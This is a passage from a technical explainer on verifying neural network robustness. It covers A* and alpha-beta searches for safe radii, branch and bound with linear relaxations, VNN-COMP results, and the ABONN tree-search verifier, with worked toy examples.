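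That argument is correct as long as nothing alters the image between storage and the network. If the software resizes or rotates the picture, the network may receive values between the original levels, so the grid has to be defined before that processing. The main obstacle is the number of images, which is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ for greyscale images with 784 pixels. Even if no pixel may change by more than one level, up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images remain, or about 10³⁷⁴.

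### How Admissible A* raises the lower bound

To avoid testing every grid input, Wu and colleagues use A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes. The program keeps a list of inputs that it has reached but not yet extended. For each input x it calculates

f(x) = ‖x − x₀‖ + g(x)/L,

which adds the distance so far to an estimate of the distance still to go. The program takes the input with the smallest f, adds everything reachable from it in one move to the list, and repeats this until the input with the smallest f is adversarial.

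By the Lipschitz argument, no adversarial example is closer to x than g(x)/L. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true remaining distance, which makes it an admissible heuristic. Every route to the nearest adversarial grid input passes through an input on the list, so if f never overestimates, the smallest f on the list is a lower bound on the grid optimum, even if the user stops the search early. In the earlier test of upper bounds, Wu and colleagues' program DeepGame used a heuristic that may overestimate, so it did not have this guarantee.

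For the search on the two-input network under L1 with step 0.3, the Lipschitz constant is again 2, because the steepest slope in a single coordinate is 2.

| Inputs extended | Best new input | Distance so far | Margin ÷ 2 | Smallest f on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0) and three others | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0) and the three others | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
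| (0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The last input has margin zero, so it counts as adversarial, and the search returns its distance of 0.9. It has evaluated 16 of the 25 grid inputs within that distance. Most of the nine it skipped are on the left, where the margin stays at 1 and f grows with every step away from the origin.

The bound applies only to grid inputs. With a step of 0.5, A* would correctly find that the nearest adversarial grid input under L1 is (1, 0), at distance 1, although the adversarial input (0.9, 0) is closer. To get a lower bound for the whole ball, Wu and colleagues subtract the covering radius, which is also 0.5 here. The result, 0.5, happens to be valid, but the theorem that allows the subtraction depends on the margin condition, which fails because the grid contains an adversarial example. Only the first value of f, at the original input, applies to the whole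 ball without any such condition.

### Where the A* sum overestimates

Both parts of f are correct, but adding them is valid only under certain norms. If the search has reached (1, 0) and the adversarial example is at (1, 1), the distance so far and the remaining distance are both 1. Their sum is 2, but the distance from the origin to (1, 1) is 2 only under L1. It is about 1.41 under L2 and 1 under L∞.

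By the triangle inequality, a route through x is at least as long as the direct distance, but a lower bound needs the opposite inequality. Under L1, the route length and the direct distance are equal if no move undoes an earlier one. The lower bound still works under L1 when moves can be undone, because every grid input can also be reached by a route that undoes nothing. As long as the search does not discard those routes, the list always contains an input on one of them, and its f is small enough for the bound to hold.

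Under L∞ the error can produce a false bound after a single step. Suppose τ is 0.35 on the two-input network, so that the nearest adversarial grid input is (0.7, 0.7), at distance 0.7. The search extends the origin and adds four neighbours, each with distance 0.35 and margin 1, so every f on the list is 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. If the search stopped here, it would falsely report that no adversarial grid input is closer than 0.85.

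A different way of combining the two parts corrects this. If moves are never undone, the change made so far and the change still to come point the same way in every coordinate. For two non-negative numbers p and q, (p + q)^k is at least p^k + q^k, so the distance to any adversarial example beyond x is at least

(‖x − x₀‖^k + (g(x)/L)^k)^(1/k).

For L1 this is the original sum of the two parts, for L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and for L∞ it is the larger of the two. In the example, the parts are 0.35 and 0.5, so the L∞ bound is 0.5, which is a valid lower bound. The correction takes no extra computation, but the bounds rise more slowly, so the search must extend more inputs before it finishes.

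In their rule for how deep to search, Wu and colleagues also assume that all nodes at the same depth are equally far from the original image. This is true under L1 when each move changes one coordinate by τ and no move undoes an earlier one. Under L2, two such moves can lead to (2τ, 0), at distance 2τ, or to (τ, τ), at about 1.41τ. A search that relies on equal distances could therefore stop before checking the closest inputs at the next depth.

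### Alpha-beta pruning in the competing game

When player I competes, A* is no longer suitable, because player I tries to lengthen the route while player II tries to shorten it. Wu and colleagues instead use alpha-beta pruning, a standard method from chess programs. It finds the same value as an exhaustive search of the game tree but skips branches that cannot affect the result.

The program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the largest distance that player I can already force, and beta is the smallest distance that player II can already achieve in the current branch. The program abandons the branch as soon as beta is no greater than alpha, because player I has a choice elsewhere that is at least as good.

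On the two-input network with step 0.25, suppose player I chooses one input at the start and keeps it. If player I chooses x₂, player II has to move it to 1.5 or −1.5, since the margin at ±1.25 is still 0.15. After checking this, the program sets alpha to 1.5. It then tries x₁ and finds that (1, 0) is adversarial, so beta is 1. Since beta is less than alpha, player I will not choose x₁, and the program can skip the remaining changes to it.

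The value is 1.5, slightly above the true 1.4 because of the step size. If the program had started with x₁, it would have set alpha to only 1 and then had to examine every smaller change to x₂ before reaching the same answer. Pruning works best when the program examines player I's strongest choice first, which in this game is the most robust feature. With an ideal order in a regular tree, alpha-beta pruning examines roughly the square root of the number of leaves, so for a tree with 10⁶⁰ leaves it would still examine about 10³⁰.

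Lower bounds are easier to obtain in this game than upper bounds. Player I can always keep to one feature, so a proof that player II needs a distance of at least 1.25 within one feature also proves that bound for the whole game. An upper bound has to cover every feature that player I could choose. In the cooperative game, upper bounds are easier to obtain.

An exhaustive search would also have settled the speed-limit sign case, where Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example in at least one feature. If a deterministic search tries every grid input in the ball that differs from the original only in this feature, and none is adversarial, then player I has won on the grid.

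### How far apart the bounds stayed

In Wu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the maximum safe radius of a handwritten digit under the L2 norm had a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84, about 237 times as large.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 2.84 is roughly equivalent to turning eight black pixels white. A distance of 0.012 is about three grey levels in one pixel, or one grey level in each of nine pixels. The lower bound therefore rules out only changes that nobody would see, while a change as large as the upper bound would be plainly visible. Almost every perturbation that a user would want to know about falls between the two bounds.

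The method does not prove the reported lower bound of 0.012, because the experiment uses L2, for which the A* sum can overestimate, although such a small value may well be correct. If the search proved 0.012 only for grid inputs, extending the bound to all inputs would also require subtracting the covering radius. For 784 pixels under L2, that radius is 14τ, or 0.055 if τ is a single grey level, which is more than four times the bound. The subtraction would leave a positive bound only if τ was smaller than about 0.0009, less than a quarter of a grey level.

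Wu and colleagues found that the gap between the two bounds widens as the number of dimensions grows. Both bounds can improve at every stage and still be too far apart to be useful.

Wu's thesis extends the method from images to video. The perturbations alter the optical flow, which describes how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Player I chooses flows and player II alters them. The thesis still uses A* for the lower bound but replaces Monte Carlo tree search with a gradient-based search for the upper bound. The lower-bound calculation doesn't depend on how the upper bound is obtained, so a user can replace either method with a better one.

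### The cost of every extra input

A count of grid inputs explains why the lower bound rises so slowly. Near an image where the margin hardly changes, A* under L1 has to extend almost every grid input at one distance before its bound can rise by another step. If all 784 pixels of a digit can move both up and down, the numbers are:

| Steps from the original | Grid inputs at exactly that L1 distance |
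|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 643 million |
| 4 | 252 billion |

At a step of one grey level, working through all four rows would raise the bound by less than 0.02. A larger step raises the bound more for the same number of inputs, but the covering radius grows in proportion, so the grid leaves more of the ball unexamined.

A better heuristic would let A* skip more of these inputs. The estimate g(x)/L shrinks as L grows, so an overestimate of L slows the search. On the two-input network, estimating L by multiplying the layer constants halves the heuristic at every input.

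Wicker and colleagues note that the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the game itself grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues prove that the computation their approach requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A full grid with n inputs and v values for each has vⁿ points, so each additional input multiplies the work by v.

The ten-input network from the discussion of sampling has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Searching a grid with a step of 0.15 and coordinates from −0.6 to 0.6 raises its certified radius from 0.1 to the exact value of 0.7. Each coordinate takes nine values, so the grid has 9¹⁰ points, or about 3.5 billion. Testing them at a million evaluations per second takes about an hour, compared with the week that random sampling needed at radius 0.75.

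With 20 inputs, the Lipschitz constant doubles to 20. No grid input can then certify a ball larger than 0.05, so the grid needs at least 15 values per coordinate instead of nine. Checking the resulting 3.3 × 10²³ points at the same speed would take about 10 billion years. However, this network contains only one ReLU, so a verifier that uses its weights has only two cases to check.

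## Branch and bound over activation patterns

In the 20-input network that the grid could not handle, every input either switches the single ReLU on or leaves it off. If the ReLU is off, the margin is 1. If it is on, the margin is 14 minus the sum of the inputs, and that sum is at most 20r in the L∞ ball of radius r. These two cases are enough to compute the exact maximum safe radius, 0.7, below which the margin is positive throughout the ball.

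Branch and bound applies the same idea to networks with many ReLUs. Unlike a black-box search, it needs the network's weights. The number of cases depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, rather than on the number of inputs.

### One linear formula for each pattern

A ReLU is active when it outputs its input z unchanged (z ≥ 0) and inactive when it outputs zero (z ≤ 0). At z = 0 both states give the same output, so either label works. The rest of the network is weighted sums and constants, so once the state of every ReLU is known, multiplying out the layers gives the margin as a single linear formula in the network's inputs.

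That formula holds only for the inputs that produce those states. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so the inputs that share an activation pattern (one state for every ReLU) form a region with flat sides, such as one of the four wedges of the two-input network. A ball contains infinitely many inputs but only finitely many patterns. Finding the smallest margin within a pattern is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it efficiently. An L2 ball needs a slightly more general solver because its surface is curved. If there are more than two classes, the verifier compares the predicted class with one competitor at a time, because the highest competing score is not a linear function.

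Many ReLUs cannot switch inside a small ball because their input z stays on one side of zero throughout it. In the two-input network at radius 0.2, neither ReLU can switch on, so one formula covers the whole ball. Only the undecided ReLUs, for which z takes both signs over the ball, add cases to check.

### Bounding a region without listing its patterns

Even the undecided ReLUs can be too numerous for a complete list of patterns, so a verifier tries to bound the margin over many patterns at once. The simplest method is interval bounds. Suppose a ReLU receives z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The smallest possible z is then

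b + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over the positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over the negative weights),

and swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the largest. If z ranges from l to u, the output of the ReLU ranges from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). Repeating this layer by layer gives a guaranteed range for the margin.

In the two-input network, the sum inside each ReLU ranges from −2r − 0.4 to 2r − 0.4 in the square of radius r. If r is above 0.2, each ReLU can output up to 2r − 0.4, so the margin is at least 1 − 2(2r − 0.4) = 1.8 − 4r. This is positive up to a radius of 0.45. The result is too low because intervals treat the two ReLUs as independent. One reaches its maximum at (r, r) and the other at (r, −r), so no input maximizes both.

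A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between them. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line has slope u/(u − l) and joins the ends of the graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces each ReLU that reduces the margin with its upper line and each ReLU that increases the margin with its lower line. Working back through the layers gives a lower bound that is linear in the inputs. Under L∞, the minimum of this bound is its value at the centre minus r times the sum of its absolute slopes.

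For the two-input network, u − l is 4r, so the upper lines have slope s = (2r − 0.4)/(4r). Adding the two lines cancels x₂ and gives s(2x₁ + 4r), which is largest at x₁ = r, where it equals 3r − 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 1.6 − 3r, so the verifier can certify a radius of about 0.533.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin, for r of at least 0.2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 1 − 4r | 0.25 |
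| Interval bounds | 1.8 − 4r | 0.45 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 1 − 2r | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.6 − 3r | 0.533 |
| True smallest margin | 1.4 − 2r | 0.7 |

Interval bounds fall as steeply as the bound from the product of the layer constants, but they start to fall only at r = 0.2, because they reflect the fact that neither ReLU can switch on below that value. This delay of 0.2 accounts for the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.45.

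### The loop at two radii

Branch and bound starts with the whole ball as its only region and repeats these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, the region is safe and needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the point where the bound is lowest. If the true margin there is zero or negative, return the input as a counterexample and stop.
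3. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU and split the region into a part where it is active and a part where it is inactive. Treat each part as a new region.

If no regions are left, the ball is safe. The order in which a verifier examines the regions affects the running time but not the verdict.

At radius 0.6, the linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2, which settles nothing. The search then goes as follows.

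| Case | Margin, or a lower bound on it | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | linear relaxation | −0.2 | split the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.4) | 0.2 | safe |
| First ReLU active | linear relaxation of the second ReLU | −0.2 | split the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | 1.4 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | safe |
| Both active | 1.8 − 2x₁ | 0.6 | safe |

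The proof needs three cases instead of four, because when the first ReLU is inactive, the bound is already positive whatever the second one does. This saves only one case with two ReLUs, but on a large network a positive bound near the top of the tree can verify billions of activation patterns at once.

At radius 0.72, the bound for the whole square is −0.56, attained at every point on the right-hand side. Suppose the verifier tests the middle of that side, (0.72, 0). The true margin there is 0.36, so the point is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits the first ReLU. With that ReLU inactive, the bound is −0.04, attained at (0.72, −0.72). The true margin there is also −0.04, so the search returns this input as a counterexample.

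### Why the search finishes

Each split fixes the state of one undecided ReLU for the rest of the branch. If N ReLUs are undecided over the ball, each branch has at most N splits, so the search ends with at most 2^N cases. Together these cases cover the ball, since every input puts each ReLU in one state or the other.

A linear program decides each final case, where the state of every ReLU is known. If no input satisfies the inequalities, the case is empty. If the smallest margin is positive, the case is safe. If the smallest margin is zero or negative, the input that attains it lies in the ball and has the case's activation pattern, so the formula gives its true margin and the input is a counterexample. The verifier can therefore decide every query, which makes it complete as well as sound.

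The proof needs an exact minimum over the final case, and ordinary bound propagation does not always supply one. Another small network shows the difference:

h(x) = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. The ball is safe. The second ReLU can only be active if x₁ is at least zero, and its output is then at most x₁, so h never falls below 0.5.

When both ReLUs are active, the margin is 1.5 + x₁ − x₂. The minimum of this expression over the whole ball is −0.5, at (−1, 1). But the first ReLU is inactive at that input, so the input does not belong to this case, and its true margin is 0.5. Interval bounds also give a minimum of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, even after the verifier restricts both ReLUs to values between 0 and 1. A verifier with only these two bounds has no counterexample and no ReLU left to split, so it has to answer "unknown".

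The missing fact is that x₁ ≥ 0 in this case, so subtracting βx₁ from the margin, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise it. A lower bound on the result is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the formula becomes 1.5 − x₂, which is at least 0.5 everywhere in the ball, so the case is safe. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best choice of such multipliers gives the exact minimum if the case contains any inputs. A tool that approaches the best multipliers in small steps may fail to settle a case whose minimum is near zero, but it can pass that case to a linear-programming solver.

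The slope α of the lower line also affects the bound. Before any split, the relaxation of h gives a lower bound of −0.5 if α = 0, −2 if α = 1 and −0.25 if α = 1/8. All three bounds are valid, but a tighter one reduces the number of splits needed deeper in the search tree.

### From yes-or-no answers to the radius

Each query tests whether one radius is safe. After the two runs above, the maximum safe radius of the two-input network lies between 0.6 and 0.72, a gap of 0.12. Bisection halves the gap with each query, so reducing a gap of w to a tolerance δ takes about log₂(w/δ) queries, rounded up. For a tolerance of 0.001, seven queries are enough here. The gap shrinks faster when a query finds a counterexample well inside the ball, because the counterexample's distance becomes the new upper bound.

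Bisection narrows the gap but may never close it. An optimiser can find the radius itself by minimising the distance. Within one pattern, the program minimises t subject to |xᵢ| ≤ t for every input, the inequalities of the pattern, and a margin of zero or less. These conditions are all linear or easily made linear. On the two-input network, the minimum is 0.7 in the upper and lower wedges and 0.9 in the right wedge, and the left wedge has no solution. The smallest value, 0.7, is the exact radius, apart from rounding in the solver.

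The optimiser does not have to solve every pattern separately. Once it has found an adversarial example at distance 0.7, it can discard any group of patterns that it can prove contains no closer one. This also works under L1. Under L2 the objective is quadratic, which commercial solvers can also handle.

### The main families of verifier

The tools differ mainly in how they compute bounds and in what they split.

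Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical case-splitting with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex, from 2017, adapts the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to repair them, and splits the ReLU only if repairs keep failing. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find their minimum distances. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. The newer NeuralSAT works like a modern logic solver and learns from each failed combination of states.

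Mixed-integer programming encodes the state of an undecided ReLU as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The solver then uses branch and bound to make a equal 0 or 1 again. This formulation can be used to minimise the distance directly, as in the 2017 study of digit classifiers that compared lower bounds with true minimum distances.

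Mixed-integer solvers compute tight bounds, but each bound takes a long time. α,β-CROWN computes looser bounds quickly. It propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound many cases in one batch, and improves the slopes α by gradient ascent. The β in its name stands for multipliers, like the one in the last example, that bring the split conditions into the bound. Ladner and colleagues describe further additions, including cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and a switch to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement from the tool's developers that a new method for discarding parts of a region more than halved the running time on some control problems. Other tools, such as PyRAT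 and CORA, propagate zonotopes, which are symmetric flat-sided shapes that record how neurons depend on shared inputs.

DeepGO, which Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska introduced in 2018, splits the input domain instead of the ReLUs and bounds each part with a Lipschitz constant. On the two-input network at radius 0.6, the margin at the centre is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which does not prove safety. If the square is divided into quarters, every input is within 0.3 of the centre of its quarter. The margins at those centres are 0.8 on the right and 1 on the left, so the lower bounds are 0.2 and 0.4. Both are positive, so all four quarters are safe. This is the covering argument from the grid, but it uses small boxes only where large ones fail.

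Input splitting works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including networks without ReLUs. However, halving every input once turns one box into 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs. Unlike ReLU splitting, which needs at most 2^N cases for N ReLUs, input splitting has no fixed limit on the number of cases and, like the ever-finer grid, can run forever in borderline cases. PyRAT's developers therefore split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

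### What the competition measured

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs each tool on instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a benchmark, which is a set of related instances, are meant to total no more than six hours. α,β-CROWN ran on a rented machine with one 24 GB GPU.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94 per cent. Of these answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92 per cent, PyRAT 79 and NeuralSAT 78. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Leaving that benchmark out lowers its share to 91 per cent. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for individual benchmarks:

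| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 100% |
| Small images (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 s on average | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
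| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 89% |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 62% |

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, has become much faster. In the original experiments, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the time limit of about two minutes, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

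Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 network has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel, which may leave few ReLUs undecided. The transformers are harder partly because they contain softmax functions and multiplications between neurons, which cannot be divided into a finite number of linear cases. A verifier can keep splitting the ranges of these operations into smaller pieces, but the termination proof above does not cover them.

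The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed the images that a single round of bound propagation could already prove safe, so the percentages are not the share of ordinary images that a verifier can certify. For the transformers, they also removed most images with a known counterexample. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer instances as safe, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and false claims about the transformers would probably go unnoticed because so few counterexamples are available to refute them.

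The preparation of another benchmark, made from networks trained to be easy to certify, is a better source for the share of ordinary images that can be verified. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 66.0 per cent and timed out on another 6.6 per cent. For a wider version of the network, it proved robustness for 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. If all the images that timed out were robust, the totals would be 72.6 per cent for the narrower network and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

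SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a gradient attack and then bounds the whole region with linear relaxations, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs comes from the removal of easy images and from α,β-CROWN's better engineering. But on the collision-avoidance networks, where easy cases were not removed, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

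Another entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, optimises from the best of them, and reports "safe" if the outputs it has seen stay within the permitted range. This does not prove that no violation exists, and its developer describes the verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the organisers counted 1,122 of its "safe" verdicts as correct and 55 of its answers as incorrect. When they repeated the count with a tolerance of one millionth, which allowed a counterexample to fall just short of violating the property, the figures became 740 and 437. SobolBox had therefore reported "safe" for 382 properties where another tool had found an input that violated the property or came within a millionth of doing so.

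α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues credited it with 2,575 solved instances and 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. The two years are not directly comparable, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. In 2026 the organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard attacks. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months, so a good record in the competition does not require hand-written software. It does not prove the software correct either.

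### Reusing failed cases

A search for the radius sends many similar queries to the verifier, which normally solves each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps some of the work from earlier queries. When a bound shows that a case contains no counterexample, the program records the combination of ReLU states that defines the case, called a conflict.

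A conflict remains valid for any smaller region inside the original one, because removing inputs cannot create a counterexample. In the two-input network at radius 0.72, the margin is at least 1.8 − 1.44 = 0.36 if both ReLUs are active. A verifier that has recorded this conflict can skip the same combination at radius 0.65. If it sets the first ReLU to active, it then needs to check only the cases where the second is inactive. A logic solver derives such restrictions from all the recorded conflicts together.

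The rule does not extend to larger radii, where the recorded conflicts may no longer hold. Bisection moves to larger radii after finding a radius safe, so it can reuse conflicts only from queries that returned a counterexample or ran out of time. This limits the benefit, since a query that finds a counterexample quickly may close few cases before it stops.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tried to find the radius for 1,000 handwritten digits, to within 0.001, on a small fully connected network. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35. The search finished for 185 digits, up from 160, but more than four in five still ran out of time. The gain was larger for queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, where the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. For these queries, the verifier splits the input region whenever it runs out of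 time. Each part lies inside the region it came from, so all earlier conflicts carry over.

### Bounding several neurons together

Better relaxations reduce the number of cases to check. The two lines around a ReLU bound it separately from the other ReLUs, and for some networks no choice of lines is good enough. At radius 0.6, the linear relaxation of the two-input network lets the combined output of its two ReLUs reach 1.2, although the true maximum is 0.8. An exact linear program with the same lines also gives 1.2. Researchers call this limit of relaxing each ReLU separately the convex relaxation barrier.

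A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. In the example, the sum of the two outputs is a convex function of the inputs, so its maximum over the square lies at a corner. Checking the four corners gives

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.4) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.4) ≤ 0.8.

With this one constraint, the margin is at least 0.2, and the verifier can certify radius 0.6 without splitting. For any radius r of at least 0.2, the same argument gives the exact bound 1.4 − 2r. But a region with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so larger networks need other ways to find such constraints. Computing constraints for every group of neurons also takes too long.

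In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules that verifiers already use to decide which ReLU to split, since those rules are designed to find neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. Every other neuron keeps its two bounding lines. On handwritten-digit networks, their version of Marabou solved 49 per cent more queries than the standard version and took 17 per cent less time.

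Both methods preserve soundness but still have an exponential worst case. They were tested inside Marabou, which did not take part in the 2026 competition, so their speed-ups do not show how much they would add to α,β-CROWN, which already uses cutting planes to tighten its relaxations.

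## Sampling-style search inside a sound verifier

Branch and bound and Monte Carlo tree search both grow a tree a few nodes at a time, and both need a rule for choosing where to grow it next. The important difference for safety is that a branch-and-bound node stores a bound that holds for every input in a set, while a node in the pixel-changing game stores statistics about one altered image, taken from random play-outs that prove nothing about the images they missed. Because its proofs rest on the bounds, a branch-and-bound verifier can borrow the selection rule of Monte Carlo tree search without weakening them.

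### What the order can change

The soundness of branch and bound does not depend on the order in which the verifier examines the cases. The open and closed cases together always cover the ball, and the verifier closes a case only when its lower bound is positive, so choosing the next case at random would still be sound.

The search order also can't make the verifier run forever, because the number of possible splits is finite. At worst, a misleading rule leaves the counterexample until last, since the verifier never splits the same case twice. In its slow cases, UCT took longer than exhaustive search because it kept returning to finished leaves.

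If the ball is safe, the order in which the verifier explores cases does not reduce the number it must bound, provided that the bound for a case and the choice of the next ReLU depend only on that case. Each case then either has a positive bound or needs a split, whatever the verifier has done elsewhere, so every order builds the same tree. On the two-input network at radius 0.6, the verifier has to bound all five nodes of that tree.

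If the ball is unsafe, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so the order in which it examines cases may matter a great deal. Suppose the first counterexample appears ten splits down and no case closes before then. A breadth-first verifier, which finishes each level before starting the next, computes 1,023 bounds before it reaches that depth, while one that goes straight to the counterexample computes at most 21.

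### How ABONN chooses the next case

*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, which explores the cases in the style of Monte Carlo tree search. For each case, a fast incomplete verifier computes a lower bound p̂ on the margin. If p̂ is negative, it also supplies an input x̂ as a possible counterexample, and ABONN runs the network on x̂ to check it. The case then gets a score:

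- −∞ if p̂ is positive, since the case is safe;
- +∞ if x̂ is a real counterexample;
- λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min otherwise.

Depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and p̂_min is apparently the lowest bound found so far. Fukuda and colleagues set λ to 0.5. A case with a very negative bound scores higher because it seems further from being safe. A deeper case also scores higher, because each split tightens the relaxation, so a negative bound deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm.

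Each iteration follows the usual steps of tree search, except that a bound replaces the rollout.

1. Selection: starting at the root, ABONN moves to the child with the larger value of R + c√(2 ln T / t). R is the child's reward, t is the number of nodes in its subtree, T is the number in the parent's subtree, and c is 0.2.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a case without children, an existing heuristic picks a ReLU, and ABONN splits the case on it.
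3. Bounding: it computes p̂ for both new cases, and their scores become their rewards.
4. Backpropagation: the reward of each ancestor becomes the larger of its two children's rewards.

The last step backs up a maximum, whereas UCT backs up an average. The root's reward is therefore −∞ only when every leaf is safe, and it becomes +∞ as soon as one leaf contains a real counterexample. ABONN reads its verdict from this number and reports a timeout if the reward is still finite when time runs out. (The printed pseudocode backs up the children's original scores, which would leave the root's reward finite for ever in a deep tree. The accompanying text describes the correct rule.)

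On the two-input network at radius 0.6, ABONN works through the same cases as the earlier search. After the first split, the inactive case is safe and gets −∞. The active case has a bound of −0.2 at the input (0.6, 0.6), but the true margin there is 0.2, so this is a false alarm. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which also becomes the root's reward. In the next iteration, ABONN must choose the active case, because no finite bonus can outweigh −∞. Both cases from the second split are safe and get −∞, so the root also gets −∞ and the verdict is "safe".

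In a larger tree, the bonus occasionally sends the search to less promising cases. Suppose the rewards of two neighbouring cases stay at 0.49 and 0.30 as the tree grows. ABONN expands two cases in the first subtree and then turns to the second.

This procedure is deterministic. The depth term has little effect in a large network. In a network with 6,756 ReLUs, it adds about 0.0015 to the score after twenty splits, while the other term can add up to 0.5, so depth affects the choice only between cases with almost equal bounds.

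### ABONN's results

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 L∞ robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They compared it with α,β-CROWN and with a breadth-first version of branch and bound that used the same bounds and the same rule for picking ReLUs.

| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Solved breadth-first | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
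| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |

On CIFAR-10, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems, compared with 76 for the breadth-first version. On MNIST it solved slightly fewer, 149 against 154.

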